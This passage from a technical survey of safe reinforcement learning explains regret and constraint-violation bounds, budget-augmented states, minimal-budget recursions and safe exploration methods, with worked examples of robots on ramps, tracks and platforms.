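SUCBVI, the algorithm by Xiong and colleagues, is closer to the problem that Shi and colleagues study. Costs belong to states, so an action's safety depends on where the robot lands, and some states may offer no safe action. The learner starts without knowing the possible next states and treats every action as safe until it has evidence to the contrary. For $S$ states and $A$ actions, its regret is of order $\sqrt{H^4SAK}$ according to the abstract, while the main theorem has $H^3$ in place of $H^4$. Total violation is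 at most of order

$$\sqrt{SHK} + S^2AH^2.$$

The second term comes from surprises, which occur when an action leads to a state that the learner has not seen it lead to before. The rest of the episode may then be unsafe, which can add as much as $H$ to the violation. There can be at most $S^2AH$ surprises. With 20 cells, 4 actions and 10 steps, the limit is 16,000 surprises and a violation of 160,000. If each action has only two possible next states, there can be at most 1,600 surprises.

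The first term comes from states that exceed the limit by too little to distinguish from noise. If every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least $g$, a learner needs roughly $1/g^2$ visits to recognise one, and each visit adds a violation of about $g$. The total violation is then about $1/g$ per state, so the first term becomes $S/g$ and stops growing with $K$. This gap $g$ is measured on the unsafe side of the limit, unlike the safety balance, which measures room on the safe side.

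Xiong and colleagues also prove that, without prior knowledge, any algorithm that keeps its expected regret below $HK/24$ on every problem must suffer violations of order $\sqrt{SHK}$ on some problem. This does not contradict the bound with $g$, because the problems can have gaps that shrink as the run gets longer. Another result concerns tasks where regret could grow more slowly than $\sqrt K$ if there were no safety limit. With the limit, any algorithm that keeps violations sufficiently low has regret of at least order $\sqrt K$ on one of these tasks.

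### The price under a limit on expected cost

A small margin slows learning similarly when the limit applies only to the expected total cost of an episode. Here the margin is the slack, $\eta$, defined as the episode's budget minus the expected cost of a known safe policy. Slack is larger than a per-step margin because it adds up over the episode. If the safe policy's expected cost is 0.2 below the limit at each of ten steps, the slack is 2.

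Random mixing of policies is allowed here, so star convexity is not needed. OptPess-LP, by Liu and colleagues, starts by repeating the known policy until even a pessimistic estimate of its cost is below the midpoint between its true cost and the budget. After that, the budget leaves room for other policies. The proof uses a hypothetical mixture that randomly selects either the best policy or the known one at the start of each episode, with probabilities that keep the pessimistic estimate of average cost within the budget. The algorithm increases its reward bonus by an amount proportional to $1/\eta$ to compensate for the reward that this mixture gives up.

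The resulting regret bound is of order $H^3\sqrt{S^3AK}/\eta$, plus a term that does not grow with $\sqrt K$ but has $\eta^2$ in its denominator when the slack $\eta$ is below 1. The extra term comes from the time spent repeating the known policy. The number of samples needed to estimate a cost to within a fixed fraction of $\eta$ is proportional to $1/\eta^2$, so cutting the slack to a quarter requires 16 times as many samples.

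Later algorithms have reduced the other factors. DOPE, by Bura and colleagues, lowers the bound to $H^3S\sqrt{AK}/\eta$. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) lowers it to $H^{2.5}S\sqrt{AK}/\eta$ with an algorithm called DOPE+. The improvement comes from a tighter allowance for errors in the estimated transition kernel. DOPE assumes the future cost could differ by as much as $H$ at every step. DOPE+ uses the fact that the variances at the separate steps add up to the variance of the total, so they can't all be large at once.

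For a million ten-step episodes with 20 states, 4 actions and a slack of 2, the three bounds are about 89 million, 20 million and 6.3 million, ignoring constants and smaller terms. Only the last is below the trivial limit of 10 million. With a slack of 0.5, that bound rises to 25 million and is no longer informative. If the slack is a fixed share of $H$, the DOPE+ bound is within a factor of about $\sqrt S$ of a lower bound for problems with no safety limit. The safety limit therefore slows learning very little in this setting when there is a safe policy with a large slack, but none of the improvements has changed how the bounds depend on $\eta$.

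These three algorithms keep separate counts for every state, which is impractical for very large problems. Kitamura and colleagues use linear features instead, so computing time does not depend on the number of states. Their algorithm, OPSE-LCMDP, returns to the known policy only when its estimate of that policy's cost is too uncertain. For the one-step version of the problem, they prove that the number of returns grows only with the logarithm of $K$ and with $1/\eta^2$. The tradeoff is a regret bound with higher powers of $d$ and $H$.

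### The bounds together

The table gives orders of growth without constants, logarithms and most smaller terms. "None" means no violation with high probability. Where the limit is on expected cost, this means that no policy's expected cost exceeds the limit. OptPess-PrimalDual is the second algorithm by Liu and colleagues, for learners without a known safe policy.

| Algorithm | What the limit covers | Known beforehand | Regret | Total violation | Where the margin enters |
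|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSVI-NEW | Each step; cost depends on the next state | Seed policy, one of its costs per step, possible next states | $dH^3\sqrt{dK}/\Delta_c$ | None | Divides the $\sqrt K$ term |
| NCS-LSVI | Each step; cost depends on state and action | A safe action in every state | $(1+1/m)\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$, plus initial phase | None | Multiplies the $\sqrt K$ term by $1+1/m$; also lengthens the initial phase |
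| LSVI-AE | Each step; cost depends on state and action | No safe actions | $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$ | $H\sqrt{dK}$ | Does not enter |
| SUCBVI | Each step; cost depends on the state | No safe actions or possible next states | $\sqrt{H^4SAK}$ | $\sqrt{SHK}+S^2AH^2$ | A gap $g$ above the limit replaces $\sqrt{SHK}$ with $S/g$ |
| OptPess-LP | Expected total per episode | Strictly safe policy and its cost | $H^3\sqrt{S^3AK}/\eta$ | None | Divides the $\sqrt K$ term; also enters a separate term |
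| OptPess-PrimalDual | Expected total per episode | Cost of some strictly safe policy | $H^3\sqrt{S^3AK}/\eta$ | Constant in $K$; cautious episodes can offset costly ones | As for OptPess-LP; a small slack also raises the violation bound |
| DOPE | Expected total per episode | Strictly safe policy and its cost | $H^3S\sqrt{AK}/\eta$ | None | Divides the $\sqrt K$ term |
| DOPE+ | Expected total per episode | Strictly safe policy and its cost | $H^{2.5}S\sqrt{AK}/\eta$ | None | Divides the $\sqrt K$ term |
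| OPSE-LCMDP | Expected total per episode | Strictly safe policy and its slack | $\sqrt{d^5H^8K}/\eta$ | None | Divides the $\sqrt K$ term; also enters a separate $1/\eta^2$ term |

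## How is the worst case tracked when some damage is allowed?

A robot that might not survive a fall from the platform can still survive a few scrapes, so a designer might require that no run exceed five scrapes. A single step may then do damage, so the agent can't judge an action by its next state alone. It also has to know how much damage it has already suffered and how much could still follow.

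### Why the agent has to remember its damage

In an example from Castellano and colleagues, an agent repeatedly chooses to go left or right, and each step left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage. Under a strict limit of 5 on total damage, the best policy goes left five times and then right. The agent is in the same state at the sixth choice as at the first, so if it sees only its current state, it can't tell when to stop going left.

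The agent doesn't need its whole history, however. Castellano and colleagues add a single number to the state, the remaining budget:

$$K_t = B - \sum_{i=1}^{t} D_i,$$

where $B$ is the total allowance and $D_i$ is 1 if step $i$ did damage and 0 otherwise. The best policy is then "go left if the budget is above zero, otherwise go right", which depends only on the enlarged state. The example's single state has become six, one for each budget from 5 to 0. Castellano and colleagues prove that policies of this simple form can earn as much as any policy that uses the full history.

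Adding the budget also turns a limit on the total into a limit on each step, since the agent only has to make sure that no step takes the budget below zero. The worst-case reasoning for hard constraints therefore applies again.

McMahan and Zhu (2024) prove in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that doesn't remember how much of its cost budget it has used can lose an arbitrarily large amount of reward, even in problems with only one state, two actions and two steps. Suppose the budget is 1 and the first step has a cost of 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. At the second step, one action has a cost of 1 and a reward of 1,000, and the other has no cost and no reward. An agent without memory must always decline the 1,000, because in half of all runs it has already used its budget. An agent that remembers the first cost can accept in the other half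 and earn 500 on average.

Sauté RL, a learning algorithm from 2022, adds the remaining budget to the state and sets the reward to minus infinity once the agent exceeds the budget. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) uses a milder penalty for tasks that never end. This penalty becomes steeper as the running violation grows, up to a fixed slope. The agent may exceed the budget for a while, but with high probability its total violation after $T$ steps is at most of order $\sqrt T$, so the average violation per step shrinks towards zero.

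### The least budget an action needs

An agent can have budget left and still be in trouble, if every way out of its current state might cost more than it has. Castellano and colleagues therefore calculate the minimal budget of each action, which is the smallest budget that is certain to be enough if the agent acts as carefully as possible afterwards. It satisfies

$$k^*(s,a) = \max_{s'} \Big[\, d(s,a,s') + \min_{a'} k^*(s',a') \Big].$$

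The maximum is over the possible next states $s'$, and $d(s,a,s')$ is 1 if the transition to $s'$ might do damage and 0 if it can't. An action therefore needs enough budget to cover the possible damage from the transition plus the least budget needed from the next state, for whichever next state makes that sum largest.

Suppose a robot can be in a hall, on a ramp or in a ditch, and has to reach a dock, where the episode ends.

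- In the hall, it can take a slow detour to the dock or drive onto the ramp, both without damage.
- On the ramp, it can cross to the dock, which succeeds 90% of the time. Otherwise it slides into the ditch and suffers one unit of damage. It can also reverse into the hall, which always scrapes one side and does one unit of damage.
- In the ditch, it can only climb back onto the ramp, which also does one unit of damage.

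To find the minimal budgets, set them all to zero and apply the formula repeatedly, using the previous round's values on the right-hand side.

| Action | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall: take the detour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall: drive onto the ramp | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ramp: cross | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ramp: reverse | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ditch: climb out | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

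In the third round, for example, crossing requires no budget if it succeeds, but if it fails, it requires 1 for the slide plus the 2 that the ditch required in round 2. Its minimal budget is therefore 3. A fourth round gives the same budgets as the third.

The robot accrues the 3 units if it is unlucky enough to slide into the ditch, then climbs out, cautiously gives up on crossing, reverses into the hall and takes the detour. A robot with a budget of 3 may therefore try to cross, while one with a budget of 2 may drive onto the ramp but may then only reverse.

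This calculation doesn't use the 90% success rate, so the results would be the same at 99.9%. Castellano and colleagues therefore have to learn only which transitions can occur, not how often they do. They assume a simulator that can sample any action in any state, so they don't guarantee that a robot stays within its budget while gathering the data.

### Why the iteration starts from zero

The formula has many solutions. Raising every minimal budget by 5, including the dock's, raises both sides by 5, so the formula still holds. Starting the iteration at 5 would lead to this inflated solution, in which even the harmless detour needs a budget of 5. A robot with an allowance of 3 would then have no permitted action.

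Starting from zero avoids this. Zero is never more than the true minimal budget, and if no value is too high before a round, none is too high after it. The values therefore rise until they reach the smallest solution, which Castellano and colleagues prove is the correct one.

The drawback is that the values are too low until the iteration finishes. After one round, crossing appears to need a budget of 1 instead of 3, so a designer who stopped there would let the robot cross with too small a budget.

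The iteration can keep raising some values forever. For example, if the robot couldn't reverse, it might slide into the ditch on every attempt to cross, so no finite amount of allowed damage would be enough. In practice, the iteration can cap each value at one more than the allowance, since any action that needs more than the allowance is forbidden anyway.

### The remaining budget as a worst-case margin

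Subtracting the minimal budget from the remaining budget gives a worst-case margin for each action:

$$m(s,k,a) = k - k^*(s,a).$$

An action is safe exactly when its margin is zero or more. Castellano and colleagues show that a policy that depends only on the state and the remaining budget respects the limit exactly when it takes only safe actions. A designer can therefore remove the unsafe actions first and then maximize reward using the rest.

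With a budget of 4, crossing has a margin of 1. If the robot slides into the ditch, it has 3 units left and climbing out needs 2, so the margin is still 1. Once it has climbed out, it has 2 units left and reversing needs 1, which also leaves a margin of 1. As long as the robot chooses the action with the smallest minimal budget, its margin can't shrink, because the calculation already allows for the worst next state, and it can grow if the next state is better than that. Choosing an action with a larger minimal budget reduces the margin. For example, crossing again after climbing out would have a margin of −1.

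This margin plays much the same role as the safety balance of Shi and colleagues, but it is defined for a particular state, budget and action instead of the whole problem. A dangerous jump in a far corner therefore matters only on routes where the robot might be forced to make it. The recursion requires that the possible outcomes of every action be known and that damage come only in whole units.

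If the allowance is zero, all that matters is whether an action's minimal budget is zero. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, study this case for a learner that starts with no knowledge. Such a learner cannot avoid some damage while it learns, but the total can be finite. In their simplest setting, the learner chooses among several machines and stops using a machine the first time it does damage. If three machines are faulty and do damage on 50%, 10% and 1% of uses, the learner uses them no more than $2 + 10 + 100 = 112$ times in total on average, and it suffers at most three units of damage, however long it continues.

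### Budgets that must hold at every moment

McMahan and Zhu allow costs of any size, including negative ones. Their anytime constraint requires the running total to stay within the budget at every step, in every possible run:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{h} c_t \le B \ \text{ for every } h\Big] = 1.$$

If no cost is negative, limiting the running total at every step is the same as limiting the final total. The two limits differ when the agent can recover some of what it has used. For example, a car that starts with a full 50-litre tank might need 60 litres for a trip and take on 40 along the way. Its net use is 20 litres, but it will run out of fuel if the filling station is 60 litres into the trip.

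McMahan and Zhu reduce this to an ordinary decision problem by adding the total cost so far to the state. They start from the first state with a total of zero and work forwards. At each step, they keep only actions whose highest possible cost leaves the total within the budget, and add the combinations of state and total that those actions can lead to. Some combinations may have no permitted action, and the planner gives these a value of minus infinity. Any standard method can then find the best policy. Choosing at random never helps, because every action the agent might choose has to be safe, so it can always take the best one.

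The enlarged problem can be huge. If every cost is 0 or 1, there are at most 51 different totals after 50 steps. But if the agent can either incur or avoid a cost at each step, and the costs are irregular amounts that differ from step to step, there may be $2^{50}$ totals, about a thousand trillion.

This difficulty probably can't be avoided in general, because the knapsack problem is a special case. A hiker is offered one item at each step and must decide whether to pack it. The item's weight is the cost, its usefulness is the reward, and the budget is the weight the rucksack can hold. The knapsack problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

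With two limits, even finding a policy that respects both is NP-hard, so finding a near-optimal one is hard too. This is because one limit can stop a total from exceeding a number while the other requires the total to reach that number by the end. The agent must then find items that add up to exactly that number, which is another classic NP-hard problem.

### Relaxing the budget slightly

The problem becomes manageable if the designer can tolerate a small budget overrun. McMahan and Zhu round each cost down to a multiple of a small unit $\ell$, so with $\ell = 0.01$ a cost of 0.377 counts as 0.37. Rounding down never makes a safe policy look unsafe, so the policy they find earns at least as much as the best one within the true budget. Rounding removes less than $\ell$ from the cost at each step, so after $H$ steps the true total can exceed the budget by at most $H\ell$.

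For 50 steps with costs of at most 1 and a permitted overrun of 0.5, the unit is 0.01 and the planner has to consider only about 5,000 totals. The method is efficient as long as there are few limits and no single cost is very large compared with the budget.

A designer who can't accept an overrun can give the planner a budget of $B - 0.5$, so that the true total never exceeds $B$. But this may greatly reduce the reward, because even a tiny cut in the budget can rule out the best plan. For example, if $B = 10$ and the only profitable route does exactly 10 units of damage, the planner can't choose it with a budget of 9.5.

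McMahan and Zhu compared the relaxed and strict versions on random knapsack problems with up to 50 steps and a 10% tolerance. The relaxed version gets at least the best reward achievable within the budget, and the strict one never exceeds the budget, so both are close to ideal if their rewards are similar. The rewards were close even in the worst of ten trials at each length. The exact method took about a minute for 15 steps, while the relaxed version took two seconds for 100.

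McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, found a way to satisfy a single budget exactly while giving up only a little reward. The state includes the reward the agent still has to collect instead of the cost so far, and the planner looks for the lowest-cost way to collect it. The planner can then round rewards and leave costs exact. It still computes the worst-case cost by taking a maximum over possible next states. The problem remains intractable with more than one such budget.

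Staying within a budget is easier if the agent can refill it and doesn't have to maximise reward. *Qualitative Controller Synthesis for Consumption Markov Decision Processes* (Blahoudek, Brázdil and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that use up a resource, such as battery charge, and can restore it only in certain states. It shows how to find, in polynomial time, a strategy with which the agent never runs out and keeps returning to a set of goal states. A follow-up, *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for MDPs with Resource Constraints* (Blahoudek, Novotný and colleagues, 2021), describes strategies that send the agent to a reload state when the resource becomes too low to continue safely. Both methods require a model of the environment. McMahan and Zhu list learning such policies without any violation during training as an open question.

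### How much to spend in unknown states

A learner in unfamiliar states must also decide when to turn back, but it doesn't know exactly how to return or how much damage it will incur on the way. *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E^4)* (Bossens and Bishop, 2021) proposes an algorithm that always reserves enough of its damage allowance for the return.

The algorithm, E4, treats a state as known once the agent has tried every action there often enough to estimate the results accurately. In an unknown state, the agent takes whichever action it has tried least often there, which Bossens and Bishop call balanced wandering. Meanwhile, it keeps an escape policy ready that leads back to known states. To judge the cost of escaping, it assumes that every step in unknown states has the highest possible cost, $c_{\max}$, and that the transitions follow the worst plausible kernel in its confidence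 set. It stops wandering and escapes as soon as

$$\text{cost so far} + \text{worst-case cost of escaping after one more step} \;\ge\; d' - c_{\max}.$$

The escape budget $d'$ is the part of the allowance that the agent may use on one visit to unknown states. The rule resembles the margin of Castellano and colleagues, but it uses the cost of returning to known states instead of the minimal budget. Wendl and colleagues use a related running check, which adds the cost so far to a pessimistic cost estimate for a known safe policy.

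The escape budget has to leave room for what the agent spent on the way to the unknown state and for what it will spend after returning. Bossens and Bishop discount costs, so that each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the step before, for some $\gamma$ below 1. If the agent took $n$ steps to reach the unknown state, at a discounted cost of $C$, then

$$d' \le \frac{d - C}{\gamma^{n}} - \gamma d_s,$$

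where $d$ is the total allowance and $d_s$ is the reserve for after the return. Dividing by $\gamma^n$ allows for the lower weight of costs that come $n$ steps later. The limit has to hold from the agent's point of view at every recent state, so the agent calculates this bound for each of them and uses the smallest.

In an example from the paper, the allowance is 25, the reserve is 5, the highest cost per step is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.98. The tightest bound comes from the state four steps before the agent entered unknown territory. Those steps cost 1, 0.5, 1 and 1, or 3.39 after discounting, which gives

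$$\frac{25 - 3.39}{0.98^4} - 0.98 \times 5 \approx 18.53.$$

Subtracting 1 for errors in the model leaves an escape budget of 17.53, about 70% of the allowance. This covers 21 steps at the highest cost per step. The way back takes three of those steps, so the agent can wander for 18.

However, the three steps are an average, and the guarantee also applies only on average. With high probability, the *expected* discounted cost stays within the allowance from every state the agent visits, but an unlucky escape may take longer and incur more cost than planned.

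E4 also requires a quick way back under every plausible kernel. An agent that has never acted in an unknown state has no data to rule out a trap there, such as a cell it can't leave. The designer must rule out such traps with prior knowledge, for example that the agent can reverse its moves. On a platform with a one-way plank, that assumption would be false and the guarantee would fail.

### Replacing the worst case with an average

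Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, keep the idea of a budget in the state but give up the worst case. Their method, budget-conditioned reachability, permits an action if its least expected future cost is within the remaining budget. That cost is

$$Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big], \qquad V(s') = \min_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

This formula averages over next states, whereas the minimal-budget recursion takes the maximum. The difference is large on the ramp. Without discounting, a failed crossing costs 2 (the slide and the climb). Crossings fail 10% of the time, and trying again after a failure has a lower expected cost than reversing. The expected cost $x$ of crossing therefore satisfies $x = 0.1(2 + x)$, so it is about 0.22. A budget of 0.3 permits crossing, although the worst case requires a budget of 3.

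The agent can't simply subtract each cost from such a budget. After a slide it would have $0.3 - 1 = -0.7$ left, in a ditch from which even the cheapest way out costs 1.22 on average, so it would have no permitted action. Brahmanage and Kumar replace the subtraction with what they call soft budget-tracking:

$$\delta' = V(s') + \frac{\delta - Q(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the old budget and $\delta'$ is the new one. The new budget is the expected cost from the new state plus the margin the agent had before. On the ramp, the margin is $0.3 - 0.22 = 0.08$. If the robot slides into the ditch, its budget rises to 1.30, and if it reaches the dock, its budget falls to 0.08. The increases after bad luck and the decreases after good luck balance out, so the expected total cost stays within the original limit.

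The guarantee for individual runs no longer holds. Each time the robot slides and climbs out of the ditch, its budget returns to 0.3 and it may cross again. In 1% of runs it slides at least twice and takes at least 4 units of damage, which the worst-case rule with an allowance of 3 would never permit. The guarantee in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the same limitation, because it covers the expected cost of every policy used during learning but not the cost of every run.

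One could also limit each action's immediate cost. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives such a limit from the budget and number of steps remaining. This can block a single very high-cost action, but checking immediate cost alone doesn't show whether a low-cost action leads to a dead end.

Budget-conditioned reachability gives a weaker guarantee, but it can learn from recorded data in settings where some risk is unavoidable. Brahmanage and Kumar trained a simulated ship on about two years of vessel movements in the Singapore Strait. In heavy traffic, it reached its goal in 88% of tests, and its rate of close encounters with other vessels was 26%, compared with 30% for the recorded captains. The method's average cost was within the limit on all 38 standard benchmark tasks, and it earned the highest reward of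 any safe method on 16. But on one navigation task, the cost averaged 0.79 times the limit with a reported spread of ±2.10, so some runs must have gone far over the limit.

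## How can the set of possible next states be learned from safe data?

Shi and colleagues give the learner a complete list of the possible next states for every state and action, so it has to learn only their probabilities and costs. If the designer can't draw up that list, the learner has to work out where an action might lead before it can safely take it.

### Why a safe learner needs the list

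Shi and colleagues argue that without the list, no safe algorithm can have regret that grows more slowly than the number of steps. If the list omits a dangerous state that can occur, the learner eventually enters that state. Including a dangerous state that can't occur may rule out the best action, in which case the learner loses reward in every episode.

Two platforms might differ only in the effect of one step, which is harmless on the first platform and earns 3 more per episode than anything else, but always ends in a fall on the second. A robot that must have at least a 95% chance of never falling can have at most a 5% chance of ever taking the step on the second platform. Until it takes the step, it observes the same things on both platforms, so its chance of ever taking the step on the first is also at most 5%. Over a million episodes on the first platform, its expected regret is therefore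 at least $0.95 \times 3 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 2.85$ million.

In the linear mixture model, the robot can often learn about the doubtful step from actions it can safely take, although the argument assumes it can't. If an outcome's features are all zero, its probability is zero whatever the weights are. In the example with dry-floor and wet-floor models, a slide of two cells is impossible if neither model allows it, and no one has to list that fact separately.

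The list doesn't have to be exact either. Extra states do no harm if they are safe and leave a safe way to continue. Even an extra unsafe state does no harm if it is listed only for actions that the best policy never needs. The learner only has to rule out the unsafe states that would wrongly keep it from following the best policy.

The argument does not apply to Xiong and colleagues' method, because the method allows violations. Its sets of possible next states start empty and grow with experience, so the learner discovers a dangerous outcome only when it happens. To avoid violations altogether, a learner has to start with sets that are too large and remove outcomes only when it can prove them impossible.

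### How many samples reveal every outcome

If the robot could try every action freely, it could find the possible next states by counting. Castellano and colleagues assume that every transition has either zero probability or a probability of at least some known $\mu$. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, they prove that

$$N \ge \frac{1}{\mu}\ln\frac{2S^2A}{\delta}$$

samples of each state and action reveal every possible transition with probability at least $1-\delta$.

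The chance of missing a transition of probability at least $\mu$ in $N$ independent samples is at most $(1-\mu)^N$, which is at most $e^{-\mu N}$. There are at most $2S^2A$ transitions to find, with the factor of 2 because each can occur with or without damage. The chance of missing at least one is therefore at most $2S^2A\,e^{-\mu N}$, and the formula sets this bound equal to $\delta$.

With 100 states, 4 actions, $\mu = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the formula gives

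$$N \ge 20 \times \ln(8{,}000{,}000) \approx 318.$$

The 400 combinations of state and action require 127,200 samples in total, or 318 each. Reducing $\delta$ to 0.0001 raises the number per combination only to about 410, but reducing $\mu$ to 0.005 raises it tenfold.

These numbers are small because the minimal-budget recursion needs only the set of possible transitions, not their probabilities. Castellano and colleagues compare their result with the number of samples needed to find a policy whose value is within $\epsilon$ of the best. Ignoring logarithms, finding such a policy takes $1/((1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2)$ samples per combination, or 100,000 for a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, while detecting the transitions takes $1/\mu$, or 20.

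However, the samples have to come from a simulator, because a real robot that took a step with a 5% fall rate 318 times would fall about 16 times. The method also depends on $\mu$ being right. A fall with a probability of 0.001 has about a 73% chance of never appearing in 318 samples, and the learner would then treat it as impossible. Without a minimum probability like $\mu$, no number of samples is enough.

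### How continuity limits the outcomes of untried actions

A robot that may take only safe actions must use what it learns from them to predict what untried actions will do. It can do this by assuming that similar actions in similar states lead to similar next states. Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019) study this approach in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*. In a deterministic problem, an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state, but the learner doesn't know which.

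Suppose a robot moves along a track, and its next position changes by at most 3 times the change in its state and action, where 3 is the Lipschitz constant. One action took the robot to 2.0, and it is considering another that differs from the first by 0.1. The new action would take it to a position within $3 \times 0.1 = 0.3$ of 2.0, which is between 1.7 and 2.3. If there is a wall at 2.2, the action is not allowed because the robot could hit the wall.

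Suppose that a second action, also 0.1 from the new one, took the robot to 1.7. This limits the new position to between 1.4 and 2.0. Both limits apply, so the position must be between 1.7 and 2.0. Even in the worst case, the robot stops 0.2 short of the wall, so it may take the action.

In general, the set of possible next states for an untried state and action is the intersection of several balls, one for each recorded transition. Each ball is centred on the observed next state, and its radius is the Lipschitz constant times the distance from the recorded state and action to the untried ones. Bıyık and colleagues use separate constants for changes in state and in action. More data can shrink the intersection but never enlarge it.

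The learner can't confirm the Lipschitz constant from its own observations. The two tried actions are at most 0.2 apart and their outcomes differ by 0.3, so the constant must be at least 1.5. But no finite set of observations can prove that it is at most 3, because the next position might change faster between the points the robot has tried. If the designer had set the constant to 1.5, the first observation alone would have limited the new position to between 1.85 and 2.15, and the robot would have taken the action even though it could have ended up at 2.3. A constant that is too high only makes the robot more cautious. With a constant of 6, the two observations together would allow positions up to 2.3, and the robot would not take the action.

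On a slippery track, the robot also has to account for random error in its moves. If each move can be off by up to 0.05, the same two observations are consistent with final positions from 1.6 to 2.1, and the gap to the wall shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1.

Learning the outcomes in this way also increases the margin under a cost limit. Suppose the track is not slippery and the cost changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance. The possible costs of the new action differ by at most 0.3 after one observation, 0.15 after two, and zero once the robot has taken the action. With a limit of 0.6 and a seed cost of 0.2, a version of the safety balance for this action would grow from 0.1 to 0.25 and then to 0.4. By contrast, the next-state spread used by Shi and colleagues stays fixed.

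Bıyık and colleagues expand the safe set one layer at a time. A state joins the set if at least one of its actions can lead only to states already in the set, so the robot can always return to where it started. To choose the next experiment, their algorithm estimates how many candidate outcomes each experiment would eliminate across all states and actions, then divides by the number of moves needed to reach the state and try the action. The expected growth of the safe set, a more obvious measure, can be a poor guide when the dynamics are continuous.

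### Enlarging the zone and pruning the model

Yang and colleagues study how far such a process can go. Their method, safe equilibrium exploration (SEE), starts from a well-calibrated model, meaning one whose set of predicted next states always contains the true next state. It also assumes that the environment is deterministic and that the learner knows which states break the limit.

The robot may act only within a feasible zone, which is a set of state-action pairs. Every state in the zone respects the limit. Every next state that the model allows for a pair in the zone is also in the zone, meaning that at least one action is permitted there, so the robot can continue safely forever.

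The zone consists of pairs because some actions in a state may be safe while others are not. In one of the paper's test problems, an object moves along a track from −20 to 20. At each step, its position changes by its velocity, and the action then changes the velocity by up to 2. At position 15 with a velocity of 3, the object moves to 18 whatever it does. It can still stop in time if it reduces its velocity by 1 or 2, but if it keeps its velocity at 3, it will be at 21 one step later.

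To find the largest feasible zone under a given model, SEE calculates a danger score, $G$, for every pair. The score is 1 if the state already breaks the limit. Otherwise it is

$$G(s,a) = \gamma \max_{s' \in \hat f(s,a)} \min_{a'} G(s',a'),$$

where $\hat f(s,a)$ is the set of next states the model allows and $\gamma$ is a number below 1. If the worst allowed next states lead to a violation in $n$ steps despite the most careful actions, the score is $\gamma^n$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a pair three steps from a violation has a score of 0.729. A pair from which the robot can avoid violations forever has a score of zero, and these pairs form the largest feasible zone. Because $\gamma$ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, and repeated application approaches it from any starting values.

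SEE then explores this zone. For every pair in the zone, it keeps only the next state that occurred in the model. For pairs outside, it removes next states that are incompatible with the Lipschitz constant. The smaller sets may allow a larger zone, which provides new data, and SEE repeats the cycle. On the track with the wall, the robot might take the new action and end up at 1.9. Another action 0.05 further away must then take it somewhere between 1.75 and 2.05, so that action becomes available too.

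The zone never shrinks, because a pair that was safe for a larger set of next states is still safe for a smaller one. In a finite problem, the zone and the model can change only finitely many times, so the process eventually stops. Yang and colleagues call the end point an equilibrium, where the zone is as large as the model allows and more data from the zone would not make the model more precise. The zone may still be smaller than the one a learner that knew the dynamics exactly could use.

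The method assumes that the robot can try every pair in the zone and that someone can start it in any state. A real robot may have to reach those states by itself. This definition of safety also doesn't require the robot to be able to return, so a robot that crosses a one-way passage to another safe area may never collect the remaining data on the first side. The return condition used by Bıyık and colleagues rules out such passages.

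### Why some continuity is necessary

Most work on safe exploration assumes continuity without proving that it is needed. The proof by Yang and colleagues starts with the largest zone possible under the current model. Any group of state-action pairs added to this zone fails at least one of the two conditions, because either the group includes a state that breaks the limit, which no new data will change, or the model allows a next state outside the combined zone. A new model can therefore permit a larger zone only if it rules out at least one such next state for a pair that the robot has not been allowed to try.

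The robot's data all come from inside the old zone. To rule out a possible next state outside it, the learner needs some assumption that relates the dynamics inside the zone to those outside. If the dynamics outside could be anything, no amount of exploration inside would rule out any of the predicted outcomes there.

The proof shows that some such rule is necessary, but the rule need not be Lipschitz continuity. A linear model connects tried and untried actions through shared weights, and a designer could also tell the robot that two distant actions work the same way.

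### Why exact pruning is hard

A next state outside the zone should remain in the model only if it could be part of the true dynamics. That is, we must be able to choose it for its own state-action pair, and one next state for every other pair, so that all the choices together satisfy the Lipschitz condition.

Yang and colleagues restate pruning as a graph problem. Each possible transition is a point, and a line joins two points if they belong to different state-action pairs and are compatible. With $N$ state-action pairs, a transition survives if it belongs to a clique of size $N$, which is a group of $N$ points that are all joined to one another. Deciding whether a graph contains a clique of a given size is NP-hard in general. However, the paper shows only that fast pruning would solve the clique problem for graphs of this kind, which doesn't prove that pruning is NP-hard.

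SEE uses a simpler test, which removes a next state if some other pair has no compatible next state at all. It repeats the test until nothing more can go. This can miss some impossible outcomes. Suppose three actions are each 0.1 apart and the Lipschitz constant is 3, so any two of their outcomes can differ by at most 0.3. The model allows these outcomes:

| Action | Outcomes the model allows |
|---|---|
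| A | 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 |
| B | 0.7, 1.4 |
| C | 0.6, 1.3 |

If A leads to 1.0, B has to lead to 0.7 and C to 1.3. Each of these is compatible with A leading to 1.0, so the simple test keeps 1.0. But 0.7 and 1.3 are 0.6 apart, which is too far for all three to hold, so A can't lead to 1.0.

Such mistakes don't make the robot less safe, because the test never removes an outcome that could be true. But they leave too many outcomes in the model, so the robot may stop exploring too soon. The simpler test still takes up to the order of $N^3M^3$ operations when each pair has at most $M$ possible next states. The track problem has 6,355 pairs, and its initial model allows up to 13 next states for each, so the bound is about 560 trillion operations.

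### How far the zone expanded in tests

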